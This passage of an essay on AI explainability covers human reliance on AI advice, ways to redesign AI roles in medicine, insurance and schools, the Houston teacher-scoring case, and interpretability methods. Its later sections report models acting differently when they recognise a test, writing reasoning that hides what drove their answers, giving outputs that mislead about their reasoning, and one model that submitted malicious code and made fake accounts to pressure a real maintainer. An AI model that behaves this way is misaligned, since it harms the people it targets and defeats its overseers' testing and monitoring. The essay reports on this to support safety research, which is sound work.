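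In both studies, participants could work out the right answer themselves if they made the effort. One study reduced the effort needed, while the other made it harder to avoid. Neither approach would help a judge much with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, because the judge cannot verify it in the courtroom, however hard they try.

### Explanations that persuade

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, feature scores or lines on a picture. Professionals today are more likely to get explanations from a chatbot, in fluent, knowledgeable-sounding paragraphs. Buijsman describes an early warning from a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked some context, consultants who used it gave answers 23% worse than those who worked without it. A short training session made the results even worse, perhaps because it encouraged people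 to copy the output.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer experiments suggest that people still struggle to judge when to rely on AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises that study, also describes an experiment in which 400 people got different kinds of warning about AI advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. It concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour.

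*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports how often people followed an AI's advice with and without an explanation in words. When the advice was correct, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. When it was wrong, they overruled it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI, but there was no sign that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

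Agreeing with the AI more often can still improve decisions. If the AI is right in 86% of cases and everyone who overrules a wrong answer finds the right one, these figures give a final accuracy of 65.7% without explanations and 69.4% with them. Even if explanations do make people overrule fewer wrong answers, they would raise average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about a third of the time. But an on-screen message praising the system might have had the same effect. And if the person's job is to catch the AI's mistakes, agreeing with it more often doesn't help.

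In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more, and people who trusted it less tended to go to the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlations were small and don't show that reading explanations creates trust, but they do suggest that the people who most need to check the AI's claims are less likely to do so. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes addressing this by showing supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low.

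The evidence is mixed. In a 2024 experiment that Buijsman cites, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who got bare answers relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after it began to make more mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology reports* (2025) found that explanations improved people's accuracy. Some participants even changed a wrong answer to the right one after reading the explanation of a wrong AI answer, apparently because the bad explanation made them reconsider. But the participants were laypeople reading reports, so the findings may not apply to radiologists, who bring different knowledge to reading scans.

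Study design may also affect the results. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, ask whether the long runs of similar tasks in these experiments make people complacent in a way that many real jobs would not. A paid participant on her thirtieth maze has less reason to pay attention than a surgeon with one patient, but a caseworker on her thirtieth benefit claim of the day may become complacent in much the same way as the participant.

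### What the failures prove

Buijsman argues that the experiments with disappointing results may have tested explanations that did not help people understand the system. In similar experiments, people who saw feature scores or counterfactuals were no better at predicting what the system would do with a new case, so they did not understand it by the standard that Speith and colleagues proposed. If the same is true here, the results provide little evidence about how real understanding would affect decisions.

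This is a fair point, but the claim that understanding improves decisions still has little evidence of its own. Buijsman adds that people probably wouldn't give each other reasons in important matters unless it led to better decisions. That may be true of colleagues, who can question each other's reasons and remember who was wrong last time, but it is a weak reason to expect the same from a list of features beside a score. A hospital choosing a system has to judge the explanations it can get, and most of those have a poor record of improving decisions.

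Buijsman also argues that a system that is more accurate at first may do worse over the years than one whose mistakes people can find and correct. Some mistakes are easy to diagnose from the outside, as when Tesla's driving software slowed cars down because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Subtler errors are harder to trace, and so is faulty reasoning that an affected person wants to contest. Buijsman concedes that knowing the cause doesn't always help, because developers can often do little more than retrain the model on different data.

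These arguments support explanations without making them a condition of using AI. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results, despite everything that can go wrong between output and decision, we cannot object to it because of its outcomes. We could still object that people are owed reasons, which Buijsman also endorses. Current methods cannot provide such reasons for large networks, so strictly requiring them would keep those networks out of serious decisions altogether.

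### Giving AI a different job

Buijsman proposes that organisations stop asking people to approve or reject an AI output that is already the decision. They can instead give AI a role that lets a person fully explain the final decision without mentioning the AI. The system can then stay opaque, because only the decision has to be explainable.

In the first case, a system helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting possibilities to consider and the most informative tests to run, without giving a diagnosis itself. The doctor orders the tests, reads the results and makes the diagnosis, and can justify it to a colleague or the patient using those results. If the system suggests a useless test, the patient loses some time and has blood drawn unnecessarily, but the result won't mislead a competent doctor.

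The greater danger is that the system will fail to suggest a necessary test. A doctor can explain a diagnosis well using the tests she ordered and never learn that another test would have overturned it. Buijsman acknowledges that the design depends on doctors still being able to tell which tests a patient needs. They may lose that skill if the system suggests the right tests for years.

The second example is a Swedish trial of breast screening. Normally two radiologists examine each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined it independently. As Buijsman describes it, the hospital called a woman back for further tests if either found signs of cancer. The arrangement saved a lot of work and detected more cancers.

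It also removes the problem of reliance, because the radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's verdict and so can't follow or overrule it. The AI adds more when it and the radiologist make different mistakes. Suppose 100 women have cancer and each reader alone would find 80. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will find 16 of the 20 cancers that the radiologist misses, and together they will find 96. If the AI misses the same 20, it adds nothing. Each reader also raises false alarms, and a woman called back only because of the AI can't find out why it flagged her scan. But she lacks an explanation only until follow-up tests give doctors their own grounds for a diagnosis.

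In the third example, a health insurer lets AI approve claims but never refuse them. The system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those with high scores, checking a sample to make sure the system stays accurate. The rest go to employees, who assess them without AI and are told that these are complicated cases needing human attention. They approve many of them. Every refused claim has therefore been examined by a person who can give reasons, and people whose claims are approved rarely ask for reasons.

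The lender could copy this by having its network approve applications when its confidence is high and a loan officer decide the others with the old formula. The applicant with one missed payment would then learn the real reason for her refusal, which is that she scored 3 and needed 4.

The network would still influence who gets refused. Suppose the insurer receives 5,000 claims from each of two groups, with the same number of valid claims in each. The network sends employees 1,000 claims from the first group and 2,000 from the second. If employees wrongly refuse 5% of the claims they see, 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second lose money they were entitled to. Employees explain each refusal without mentioning that the network doubled the second group's risk. Only figures on outcomes would reveal this. So this design needs the kind of testing that defenders of reliability recommend,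 even though its purpose is to provide reasons.

The employees also have to judge claims independently of the system. They know that they only receive claims the system declined to approve, and anyone who takes this as a hint of fraud is relying on its output. Telling them that the cases are complicated is meant to prevent this, but Buijsman cites no evidence on how well it works.

### Where the roles can't be separated

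The insurer's design depends on approvals doing little harm to anyone. If the AI pays a claim it shouldn't have, the company loses some money. Loans are less clear, because a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than if the lender had refused her. With parole, wrongly granting or denying release can be disastrous, and a system allowed only to recommend release would still be making a decision that could lead to someone's death.

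When there isn't enough for everyone, approving some people also harms the others. If an employer can offer ten interviews and an AI system fills eight of them, everyone else must compete for the remaining two, even if the system never rejects anyone. The same is true of donated kidneys and university places.

The sepsis and screening examples depend on a further test that gives doctors their own grounds for a decision. No comparable test exists to show whether a defendant will reoffend or an applicant will be good at a job. A person could decide these cases without seeing the AI's output, but then even an accurate AI contributes nothing. In other cases there is no time for a further test, as when an emergency operator has seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest.

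In intensive care, it can be hard to find another role for AI. The system that Nagendran and colleagues tested suggests a dose, which is what the doctor has to decide. She could work out her own dose before looking at the system's, but if the two differ, she still has to choose between her judgement and an output she can't check, and nobody knows the right dose for that patient. A hospital can have doctors prescribe without the system and give up any benefit it might bring, or run a trial to see whether patients do better when their doctors have it. If they do, the hospital will still have to decide whether the improvement justifies using doses that no doctor can fully explain.

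## What do teachers need to know?

Unlike a doctor given a suggested drug dose, a teacher can often check an AI system's output directly. If a program gives an essay 11 marks out of 20, she can read the essay and mark it herself. But if she does this for every essay, the program saves her no time. She also has to justify the mark to the pupil and sometimes to his parents, and she may have to teach the class how such programs work. Some school districts have also used an algorithm to score teachers.

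Teaching is a useful test of the view that explanation comes in degrees, because a teacher can be the decision-maker for one AI output and the person affected by another.

### One person in several roles

A teacher who uses AI to help make decisions mainly needs to know when to overrule it. Suppose a program for detecting chatbot essays checks 1,000 submissions, of which 100 were written by chatbots and 900 by pupils. It flags 90 of the chatbot essays and 18 of the pupils' own. The program wrongly flags only 2% of the honest essays, but 18 of the 108 essays it flags, or one in six, are honest work. A teacher who knows this will talk to a pupil before accusing him. She could not learn this error rate from a list of the features that made his essay look suspicious.

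To explain a result to a pupil, teachers need the reasons for it in words the pupil understands. Parents may also ask why the school uses the program and who is responsible for it. To teach a lesson about AI, teachers need to understand how systems learn from examples and why they fail, but not the details of any particular product. If an algorithm scores teachers' own work, they need enough information to find a mistake in the score.

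*Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into novices, advanced users and experts. A working group of the European Digital Education Hub, an online community started by the European Commission, wrote the report, which gives only the group's own views. The group lists most teachers as novices, alongside pupils, patients and loan applicants, but lists physicians and loan officers as advanced users because they make decisions with AI. It overlooks that a teacher who marks essays with AI also makes decisions with it. She needs to know more about the technology's errors than her pupils do, even if she knows no more about the technology itself.

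Writers who take a socio-technical view of AI in education, which treats a system as software plus the people and institutions around it, also argue that whether a system is explicable depends on the audience. They add that non-experts need either a simpler explanation or someone they trust to interpret the technical one. In a school, that person is usually the teacher.

A teacher who simplifies a false explanation for her class passes on the error, so she needs some assurance that the explanation is correct.

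### Explanations in the language of chemistry

*The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance of AI* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025) studied how 41 working chemistry teachers responded to AI recommendations with different kinds of explanation. The study used a within-subject design, comparing each teacher's responses to the different kinds. A teacher who distrusts all software doesn't distort this comparison, because she brings the same distrust to every explanation.

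The researchers measured how understandable the explanations were, how much the teachers trusted the recommendations and whether they accepted them. These three measures tended to rise and fall together. Explanations in terms of chemistry were easier to understand than those in terms of data. Teachers' willingness to adopt such systems also depended on their views about teaching and on whether the system might reduce their workload.

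Teachers may find an explanation more useful when it is in terms of the subject they teach. In an invented example, a program recommends that a pupil practise balancing equations. An explanation in terms of data might be that her answers to questions 4 and 9 resemble those of pupils who later did badly. One in terms of chemistry might be that she changes the formula of a substance to make the atoms add up, for instance by writing H₂O₂ instead of H₂O. Her teacher will know this mistake, can look for it in the pupil's work, and knows how to correct it.

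It is less clear whether the teachers' greater trust was warranted, because understanding, trust and acceptance don't measure the quality of the recommendations. All three would still have risen if familiar chemistry had made teachers accept bad advice more readily. To find out, researchers would have to include some wrong recommendations and see whether teachers overruled more of them when the explanation was about chemistry. They might, because explanations have helped people most when they made an answer easier to check. But fluent chatbot explanations have also made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

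In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert studied adolescents' trust in recommended exercises and advised researchers to include placebo explanations as another check. These look like explanations but give no useful information. If a placebo raises trust as much as a real explanation does, people are responding to being given an explanation rather than to its content.

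*What Explains Teachers' Trust in AI in Education Across Six Countries?*, by Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, connects trust with a teacher's willingness to accept vulnerability by using the technology in everyday teaching. But much of the risk falls on pupils. If a teacher wrongly trusts a recommendation, a pupil could spend a month on the wrong exercises.

Other studies give a mixed picture of how well people in education judge when to trust AI. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student* (2024) cites a study by Szymanski and colleagues of an AI system that writes the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. When the system performed poorly, teachers preferred to rely on their own knowledge of the subject instead of the explanations. This was the right choice, and they were able to make it because they could see for themselves that the options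 were bad.

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports a study in which participants compared explanations about students that came from either teaching assistants or models. The explanations differed slightly in one scenario and a lot in another, and in a third the predictions differed too. As the differences grew, participants trusted the models less but trusted the assistants just as much, although the assistants' reasoning was identical to the models'. When two predictions conflict, at least one is wrong, whoever made it. A human assistant can answer further questions, which may justify some extra trust, but it doesn't justify ignoring the conflict.

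Chatbots can also write explanations in the language of a subject. In *Human Experts Vs. LLMs*, ChatGPT described pupils' knowledge of chemistry, based on groups that another program had found in their test answers. Sixteen chemistry teachers evaluated these descriptions alongside ones by human experts. Teachers are well placed to judge whether such a description makes chemical sense, but they can't tell from the text alone whether it gives the real reason the other program put a pupil in a particular group.

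### What the European report asks of schools

Bellas and colleagues want teachers to review AI outputs before acting on them, watch for bias, and be able to tell pupils, parents and colleagues why they use a tool. They say pupils should learn to question AI, reflect on their own progress and be open about how they used AI. They say developers should explain which data led to a recommendation, how uncertain it is and whom to contact about it, and should let teachers override it. They ask policymakers for common requirements on explanations, regular fairness checks, a European list of AI skills, and money for training.

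Some examples of explanations are specific enough for a school to put in a contract. A tutoring program might explain that it chose a geometry problem because the pupil had reached 80% in the algebra it requires. It might also alert staff that girls were getting 30% fewer advanced tasks than boys with the same results. The explanation helps a teacher decide about one pupil, while the alert would help a school head more, because nobody could discover that pattern from one pupil's exercises.

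The paper also recommends that teachers learn to explain how AI systems work in general, through training that isn't tied to specific products, so that schools don't become dependent on one supplier. Elsewhere, it recommends that staff know the purpose and limits of the tool they use. The two recommendations suit different roles. General knowledge is enough for a lesson about AI, but a teacher who marks with a particular program needs to know how often it is wrong.

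One suggested lesson for older pupils needs no advanced mathematics. The class trains a program to recognise fruit, first with equal numbers of pictures of each fruit and then with 100 pictures of apples, 10 of bananas and 10 of oranges, and tests both versions on new pictures. Pupils can then see how much the program's mistakes depend on the examples it learned from.

Issa and Romeike (2026) likewise think computing lessons can help people make sense of AI systems, and hope this will lead to real trust instead of blind confidence. Klein and Roepke (2026) have a broader preliminary list of what teachers and pupils might need to know. Besides the data, the technology and its errors, it includes money, the teaching principles behind a product, and how the product models what a learner knows. They plan to ask teachers which of these they want.

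Pupils can also learn by trying a system out. *Designing Visual Explanations and Learner Controls to Engage Adolescents in AI-Supported Exercise* (2024) describes a tool that lets adolescents adjust the difficulty of a series of exercises chosen by AI and see the likely effect before they start. This gives pupils some control, even if they can't explain how the system works.

The advice from Bellas and colleagues is weakest on technical methods. They repeatedly recommend SHAP and LIME, which explain outputs in terms of data, the kind of explanation the chemistry teachers found harder to understand. These methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same output. Bellas and colleagues recognise that explaining AI could take time away from teaching, and that people may come to care more about the explanations than about the problem the system was meant to solve. They want clear evidence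 from schools that AI improves education. Their own scenarios are invented, so the scenarios illustrate the recommendations but don't test them.

### An essay marked by a program

In one of these scenarios, a university's grading program gives consistently lower marks to students from other language backgrounds. Suppose a school buys a similar program, and it gives 11 out of 20 to a pupil's essay on whether the town centre should ban cars. His teacher has 120 essays to mark, which would take her 20 hours at ten minutes each. If the program shows which passages each mark is based on, and she can check each essay in three minutes, it would take her six hours.

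A teacher can check some explanations from an essay-marking program more easily than others. "Vocabulary: minus 1.4 points" gives her little to check. If the explanation is instead that the second paragraph gives no evidence for its claim that shops would benefit, she can read that paragraph and decide whether she agrees. She still can't be sure that the missing evidence lowered the mark, because the program may have produced the criticism after calculating the mark. She or the developer could test this by adding evidence and running the essay through the program again.

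To find out whether the program is unfair to some pupils, someone has to look at many essays. Bellas and colleagues suggest permutation feature importance, a method that shuffles the scores for one feature among the essays and measures how much less accurate the program's marks become. Suppose the program's marks normally differ from teachers' marks by 1 point on average. If shuffling the vocabulary scores raises that difference to 2.5 points, but shuffling the structure scores raises it only to 1.2, the program relies much more on vocabulary than on structure.

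That alone doesn't prove bias, because better essays may use a wider vocabulary. A more direct test is to take essays that were all given 14 marks by teachers who didn't know the writers. If the program gives native speakers 14 on average and everyone else 12, it underrates the non-native speakers.

The people involved would then need to be told different things:

| Person | What they need to be told |
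|---|---|
| **Teacher** | What the program rewards; how far its marks differ from teachers' marks, and for which pupils; which passages led to this mark; how to change it |
| **Pupil** | That a program helped to mark the essay; what cost him marks and how he could write better; how to ask his teacher to mark it again |
| **Parent** | Why the school uses the program; who decides the final mark; what happens to the child's data; how to appeal |
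| **School head** | How well the program works for pupils like the school's own; how often teachers change its marks; whether it saves time; who is responsible for errors |
| **Developer** | Which features drive the marks; whose essays the program learned from; which marks teachers changed, and why |

The explanation given to the pupil is the hardest to get right. If the program gives higher marks for long words, the teacher could truthfully tell him that longer words would have raised his mark, and he might then get better marks for worse essays. Bellas and colleagues warn that explanations can interfere with learning and want them to fit the aims of the course. But a school can't solve this by giving the pupil a false reason that would teach him more. The program shouldn't be deciding the mark if its real grounds aren't worth teaching.

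None of these people needs a full account of the program, though the developer needs to know far more about it than the parent does. Of the four levels used for hospitals, the parent mainly needs the first three and the pupil needs the fourth. The AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but the main duties for them don't apply until December 2027.

### Houston's secret scores

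Teachers in Houston, Texas, could not ask a person to check the ratings an algorithm gave them, as a pupil with a bad mark can ask a teacher to read his essay. From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District judged teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. In 2012 it made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left in each of the three school years to 2014.

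The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how a private company, SAS, calculated the scores. SAS compared the progress of each teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it was. If a teacher's pupils fell 3 points short of average progress and the standard error was 1.5, her index was −2.00 and her rating was "below". At −2.01 it would have been "well below", the lowest of the five ratings.

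The teachers' union and several teachers sued in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*. Teachers had received a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results, and a list of the pupils who counted towards their score. But SAS kept its software and formulas secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. The union's expert had much more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

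An error in one teacher's score could also affect everyone else's. Imagine three teachers whose pupils improved by 4, 6 and 8 points. The average is 6, so the first teacher is 2 points below it. If the 8 was a typing error for 5, the correct average is 5 and the first teacher is only 1 point below it. She could not have found that mistake by checking her own pupils' results. In Houston, the district told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change all the other scores.

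On 4 May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers could pursue their claim that the district had denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the government takes away something like a job. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. The laboratory had described its methods, but someone had destroyed the urine samples, so the controllers couldn't have them retested. An appeals court had held that this was unfair, and Smith thought the teachers were in the same position.

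The district objected that the teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district still couldn't violate its employees' rights to protect those secrets. If the district couldn't make fair decisions with a secret algorithm, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The district also argued that teachers didn't need to be able to reproduce a score to the last decimal, but Smith pointed out that a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating.

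The district won on the other claims. One of the teachers' experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results, and Smith held that the Constitution lets governments use even blunt tools if they are rational. Smith also rejected the claim that the system was too vague. Teachers knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score and knew in general how the system measured their work.

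The two sides settled in October 2017 without a trial, so there was no final judgment on the due process claim. According to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she couldn't independently test or challenge her score. The national teachers' union, AFT, added that the district would set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals and would pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* (2017) described the settlement more broadly, as an agreement to stop using the system. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016, but the condition in the press release would have allowed it to use scores that teachers could check.

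### Whether they had to recompute their scores

A general understanding of the method was enough for teachers to know what the district expected of them, which is why the vagueness claim failed. Published figures on how much scores varied from year to year would also have helped teachers and voters argue about the policy. But a teacher facing dismissal could have understood the method and still not known whether someone had entered the wrong test results.

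To find that out, someone had to be able to recompute her score. An independent expert could have done this for the teacher, given the code and the test results of all the pupils in the comparison. The expert would have had to keep those results confidential. If the district couldn't arrange this, it could still have judged its teachers in other ways.

An expert with a neural network's code and data could rerun it and get the same score without being able to follow how the network produced it. Rerunning it would reveal a data-entry error or a fault in the original run. The Houston teachers didn't need a readable model to have their scores checked this way, but they did need the secrecy to end, at least for someone who could check on their behalf.

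A correctly calculated score could still be unfair. Smith treated whether SAS had calculated a score properly as a separate question from whether the score measured good teaching. Suppose a teacher was ill for three months and her pupils fell behind under a substitute. Recomputing her score would only produce the same number. She would need to know whether the calculation allowed for her absence, and to have a hearing before someone who could set the score aside. She might learn from the general description whether the method allowed for absences, but with dismissal at stake she would need evidence that it had allowed for hers.

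## Can developers do without an account of a model's insides?

An independent expert with SAS's code and data could have recomputed a Houston teacher's score. The companies that build large language models can also recompute any answer, but they often can't explain why the model gave that answer rather than another.

Developers have the strongest case for needing a full account of a model's insides. A doctor or a teacher deals with one output at a time and can sometimes check it against other evidence. A developer decides whether to release a model that will act for millions of people in situations nobody has foreseen. Doctors, schools and regulators also get most of what they know about the model from its developer.

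### Why good test results may mislead

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers need to see inside their most powerful models before the world comes to depend on them. "Interpretability" here means the study of how a model works internally.

Part of the argument for understanding a model's insides is that tests cover only the situations someone tried. For example, developers add filters to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, but there are a huge number of ways to trick the model, and developers discover each one only by trying it. Someone who understood the model's insides might be able to block them all.

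A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so developers who worry that it will deceive them can't rely on its good behaviour while they watch. Amodei compares relying on it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may help an investigator but doesn't settle the matter.

Developers also need an account of a model's insides to check their repairs. They can retrain a misbehaving model until it passes the tests it failed, but the retraining may have taught it only to pass them. Amodei would rather inspect the model's insides before and after a repair, as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see how the treatment is going.

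These are good reasons to look inside, but they don't require a full account. The argument for a full account is that a partial one can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. If researchers understand 97% of a model and find nothing that would lead it to sabotage its developer's work, the sabotage could still depend on the remaining 3%.

Even Amodei, a prominent advocate of looking inside models, would accept less than a full account. In the essay, his long-term hope is a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems", and Amodei expected a reliable scan for even very advanced AI within five to ten years. Such a scan could find problems without explaining the whole model, as a medical scan can find a tumour without explaining the whole body.

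### How researchers find a feature

Amodei thinks most single neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Cammarata disputes this in an essay, but most current methods assume it is true.

For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent cats, cars and bridges. One unit of "cat" activates only the first neuron, written as (1, 0). One unit of "car" activates only the second, (0, 1), and one unit of "bridge" activates both, (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own because it responds to both cats and bridges, but the three patterns across both neurons are easy to tell apart. Researchers call such patterns features.

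In a real model nobody knows the patterns beforehand. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's internal numbers:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and record the numbers in one of its layers.
2. They train the second network to rebuild each recorded set of numbers by adding up patterns, each multiplied by a strength.
3. They collect the passages in which a pattern was strongest and look for what these have in common. With millions of patterns, another AI system does this and writes the labels.
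4. They strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running and see how its output changes.

In the second step, training makes this sum as small as possible:

(recorded numbers − rebuilt numbers)² + λ × sum of the strengths

The first part penalises inaccurate copies. The second discourages the network from using many patterns at once, and λ controls how strongly, much as it set the penalty for an extra rule in CORELS. If the recorded numbers are (2.1, 2.1), the network could rebuild them exactly as 3 × bridge, or as 2.1 × cat plus 2.1 × car. The strengths add up to 3 for the bridge and 4.2 for the cat and car, so the penalty favours the bridge.

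The fourth step matters most, because until then a label is only a guess. A pattern might appear whenever a text mentions bridges but have no effect on what the model writes. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to activate one for Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this chain by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment identified an intermediate step and showed that the answer depended on it, whereas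 LIME and SHAP could only have shown that the word "Dallas" mattered.

### How much stays unexplained

Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024. Nobody knows how many concepts a model contains, but Amodei thinks even a small one may contain a billion or more. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

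Tracing whole answers is even harder. The 2025 paper reported that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried, and even then the method captured only part of what the model did. The rebuilt numbers never match the recorded ones exactly, so some of the model's activity always falls outside the features. Anyone who needs to rule out a dangerous mechanism has to worry about this remainder, because the method gives no reason to think it is harmless.

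The experiments with changed features also show only that a feature can affect an answer, and the model may have another way of reaching the same answer that nobody has found. If the lender's engineers switched off a group of neurons that respond to postcodes and the gap between neighbourhoods shrank, they still could not conclude that the network had stopped using postcodes entirely.

### The case for partial answers

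Some of the field's leaders have stopped aiming for a full account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, had shifted over the past year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that directly affect safety. Nanda had already explained the change in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, in which the interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view: the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". Lindsey reported in 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved in a similar direction.

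The DeepMind team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that stand in for the real one and have a measurable result. For example, researchers might train a model to conceal a fact and count how often a method recovers it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only if those fail.

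One simple method is a probe. To build one, researchers record a layer's numbers while the model processes two kinds of examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, then fit a formula that distinguishes the two. The formula is the same type as the lender's old one, with the layer's numbers in place of income and missed payments. A company could run the probe on every conversation as an alarm, even if nobody knew how the rest of the network worked. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" but work. They can also fail as the model that recognised horses by a copyright mark did, if all the deceptive examples happen to share some irrelevant feature.

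Steering is another simple method, in which researchers add a pattern to a layer's numbers or subtract it. It can help when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 test scenarios, but in 9 after researchers weaken the pattern that appears when it recognises a test. Any interference may make a model behave oddly, so they also try weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount, and the model misbehaves in 2. Most of the increase from 1 to 9 then comes from the model no longer recognising the test, and the original result was too favourable.

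Anthropic ran experiments of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. According to the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, weakening such patterns led to moderately more misbehaviour in some cases. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's work to argue for the new approach, because simple steering had been more effective than complicated methods. Anthropic used partial knowledge of the model's insides to judge how far to trust its test results before the release.

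Nanda wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. Combining methods helps only if they tend to miss different things, as with the radiologist and the AI system that read the same scans. If a model recognises that it is being tested, a hundred tests may all miss the same problem. A probe may still catch it, because a model that changes its behaviour in a test doesn't necessarily change the internal numbers that the probe reads.

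A portfolio still can't prove that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Defenders of partial answers can reply that no other safety-critical field requires such proof, but they have to accept some risk that they can't yet measure the way an aircraft regulator would. Their disagreement with Amodei is smaller than the word "dead" suggests, since both sides want methods that detect problems. They differ mainly over how much detection will improve if researchers keep working toward a complete account.

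### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to read its own account. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it for signs of trouble, both by reading it themselves and by using monitoring programs.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. So in most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found a plausible argument for the hinted answer and no sign of the hint. Both models are long out of date, so the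 rates may be different now.

An explanation that a model gives after its answer can be wrong for a simpler reason: the model may have learned to explain a task separately from learning to do it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how a model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, an explanation it had presumably learned from texts by people.

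A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is still useful evidence, though it can be incomplete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied whether models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its reasoning. In those cases the reasoning was more informative, and an investigator who saw only the output would have missed the discrepancy.

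### Replaying an incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' hacking skills. The test allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

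In its written reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with different information to investigate whether this belief explained the attack.

Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks they periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The investigators took a summary from just before the attack and added statements implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated every website's responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

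This applies the method behind counterfactual explanations to a long task instead of a loan decision. If the model attacked because it took the maintainer for a simulation, enough evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack.

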